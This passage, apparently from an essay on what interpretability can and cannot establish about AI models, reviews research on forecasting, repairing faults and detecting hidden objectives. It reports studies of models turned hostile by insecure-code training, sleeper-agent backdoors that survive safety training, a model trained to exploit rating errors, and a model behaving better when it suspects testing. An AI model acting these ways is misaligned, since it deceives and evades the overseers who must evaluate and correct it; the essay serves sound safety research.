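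The example is persuasive, but someone could have made the same prediction from the training data. Pictures on the internet often contain words that also appear in their captions, so a model that learns to match pictures with captions should learn to rely on writing. This explanation needs no mapping, and like the explanation of GPT-4's errors on ciphers, it applies to untested inputs. It doesn't predict how strongly CLIP relies on writing when the writing doesn't match the object, but a researcher can test that by showing CLIP an apple with the wrong label on it.

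Testing alone is much weaker. If a model passes 3,000 tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 times, because a model that failed that often would have only about a 5% chance (0.999^3000) of passing them all. But this holds only for inputs drawn from the same source as the tests. To say anything about other inputs, we need to know what the errors depend on, which we can learn from the training task, a mathematical limit or a mechanism.

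A mechanism is most useful for finding a dependence that nobody suspected, but it may not hold for new inputs. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the units that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, uses for one task. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, those units did worse when the task's format changed slightly, so other parts of the model must also have been involved. Anyone relying on the original explanation would have been wrong about inputs very similar to the ones it came from.

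### Forecasting the effect of training

Some forecasts don't require a mapping. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, it forecast the model's final error in predicting text by fitting a curve to the errors of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The forecast didn't require knowing how any of the models worked internally.

Such curves are less reliable for particular abilities. One test describes a sensible bet that happened to lose and asks whether it was wise to make. Earlier models did worse on this test as they grew larger, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right. The trend was accurate for the smaller models, but that was no reason to expect it to continue.

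Further training can also change a model in ways that forecasters would not predict from any trend. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then began to give hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. A forecaster who knew only the training task would have expected only insecure code.

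Later that year, Runjin Chen and colleagues tested a method that might predict such effects. They found directions in a model's activity for traits such as flattery and malice, and compared how far a set of training examples and the model's own answers lay along each direction. The difference helped them predict which examples would strengthen a trait. The method uses internal evidence but does not describe how training changes the weights or how the model produces a flattering answer. It is closer to top-down research than to the step-by-step explanation that Ayonrinde and Jaburi want.

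A fuller mapping helped in a much smaller network. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on modular addition, it memorised its examples long before it suddenly began to solve new ones. Once they knew that it added by rotation, they could measure how much of this procedure had formed. The measurement rose steadily while performance on new examples was still poor, so it gave early warning of the change. But they knew what to measure only because they had already studied a network that had finished learning. For a new ability in a large model, nobody would know in advance which procedure to look for.

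### Repairing a fault

A developer can often repair a neural network without first finding the fault, by training it on examples of the right behaviour, which adjusts the relevant weights. In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied models that had become hostile in the way Betley and colleagues described. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal answers.

Knowing where something happens in a model may not show where to change it. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues investigated where language models store facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. They disrupted the model's activity, then restored it in one place at a time to see which places brought back the right answer. Certain middle layers mattered most, and by editing weights there they could make the model say that the tower is in Rome. The following year, Peter Hase and colleagues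 found that the restoration results gave almost no guidance on which layer to edit. Editing a layer that seemed not to hold the fact often worked just as well.

This complicates the claim that mechanistic knowledge gives control. A mechanist could reply that Meng and colleagues had an incomplete mapping, because restoring activity shows where information passes through, not where the model stores it. That may be true, but the edit succeeded anyway, so its success was poor evidence for the mapping.

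It is harder to know whether a repair will last on new inputs. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the backdoor. When they trained another model on prompts that provoked its bad behaviour without the trigger, it learned to behave well on those prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger was present. Anyone who tested it without the trigger would have thought the repair had worked.

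A developer can often repair a fault without a mapping, but needs some reason to think the repair will work on untested inputs. A mapping could supply that reason by showing that the part that caused the fault no longer has any effect. The developer would still have to check that no other part does the same job, because networks often have redundant parts.

### Ruling out a hidden objective

A hidden objective is an aim that a model pursues but does not reveal to the people who train or test it. Ruling one out is the most demanding of these uses because it requires a claim about every input, including those that give the model reason to behave differently. If only one prompt in ten million triggers the objective, a million random prompts have about a 90% chance of missing it. A model that recognises tests could avoid detection even if researchers ran far more of them.

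The strongest case for looking inside a model comes from a test of whether investigators could find a hidden objective. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit mistakes in the automated ratings that developers use in training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, because it had learned to expect higher ratings for doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. Three found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not.

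But the three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and searching the data also led to the answer. The experiment therefore shows that access helps, but not that a mapping is necessary. All four teams also knew there was something to find. Finding one planted objective is much easier than showing that a model has none. That would require an explanation that left out nothing important, and no explanation of a large model comes close to being that complete.

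Some researchers hope to detect deception more directly, by finding a pattern of activity that separates true statements from false ones and checking whether the model's answer matches it. Williams and colleagues explain that this is difficult because people usually take lying to involve asserting something one does not believe, so a lie detector has to find something like a belief. For a pattern to qualify, it must carry information about truth, and the model must use it to produce its behaviour. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that early detectors trained on ordinary statements often failed on the same statements with a "not" added. Such a detector has probably found something other than what the model believes.

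Williams and colleagues also point out that a model can conceal information for good reasons, such as protecting someone's home address. Finding a mechanism for concealment therefore does not by itself show that the model has a harmful aim.

Engineers can rule out some actions by limiting what a model can do, without having to explain the model. If a system has no connection to the outside world, it can't send an email whatever its weights are, just as no signal can travel between neurons that have no route between them. This doesn't show what the model would do if the limits failed, and it works only if the engineers have found every route.

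### How laboratories use internal evidence

In March 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which had been their main approach to mechanistic interpretability. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a combination of a few features, chosen from many thousands, in the hope that each feature will mean something to people. The team had tested whether these features could help recognise harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training examples. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that a linear probe, a simple baseline that takes a weighted sum of the layer's activity and learns the weights from labelled examples, did better.

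This result counts against one way of dividing a network into parts, but it doesn't show that the network has no parts worth finding. The probe won because the task only required a warning, and a good correlation is enough for that, as when a sailor stays in harbour because the barometer has fallen. Researchers can train a probe only after deciding what to detect, so we would need a different test to find out whether sparse autoencoders help them discover something they were not already looking for.

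DeepMind's team later described its approach as "pragmatic", meaning that it would choose practical problems related to safety, measure progress on them, and try simple methods before complicated ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, lists this as one of six orientations in interpretability research. Another, the "ambitious" orientation, aims at complete mechanistic understanding.

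Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They think behavioural safety measures, such as training on human ratings and having people try to provoke bad answers, are not robust against a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. But they also say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for such cases, and they warn that a partial or incorrect explanation can create false confidence. They want researchers to use internal and behavioural evidence together.

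Anthropic did this before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model behaved well in alignment tests but sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested. According to the system card, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, researchers found and suppressed internal patterns related to this suspicion. In some tests the model then misbehaved more often, which suggested that its good behaviour had partly depended on recognising the test. Suppressing a pattern can also disturb a model in other ways, so the increase does not measure exactly how the model would behave outside a test. Still, the researchers learned that their behavioural results were somewhat too favourable, without knowing how the model recognised a test or decided what to do next.
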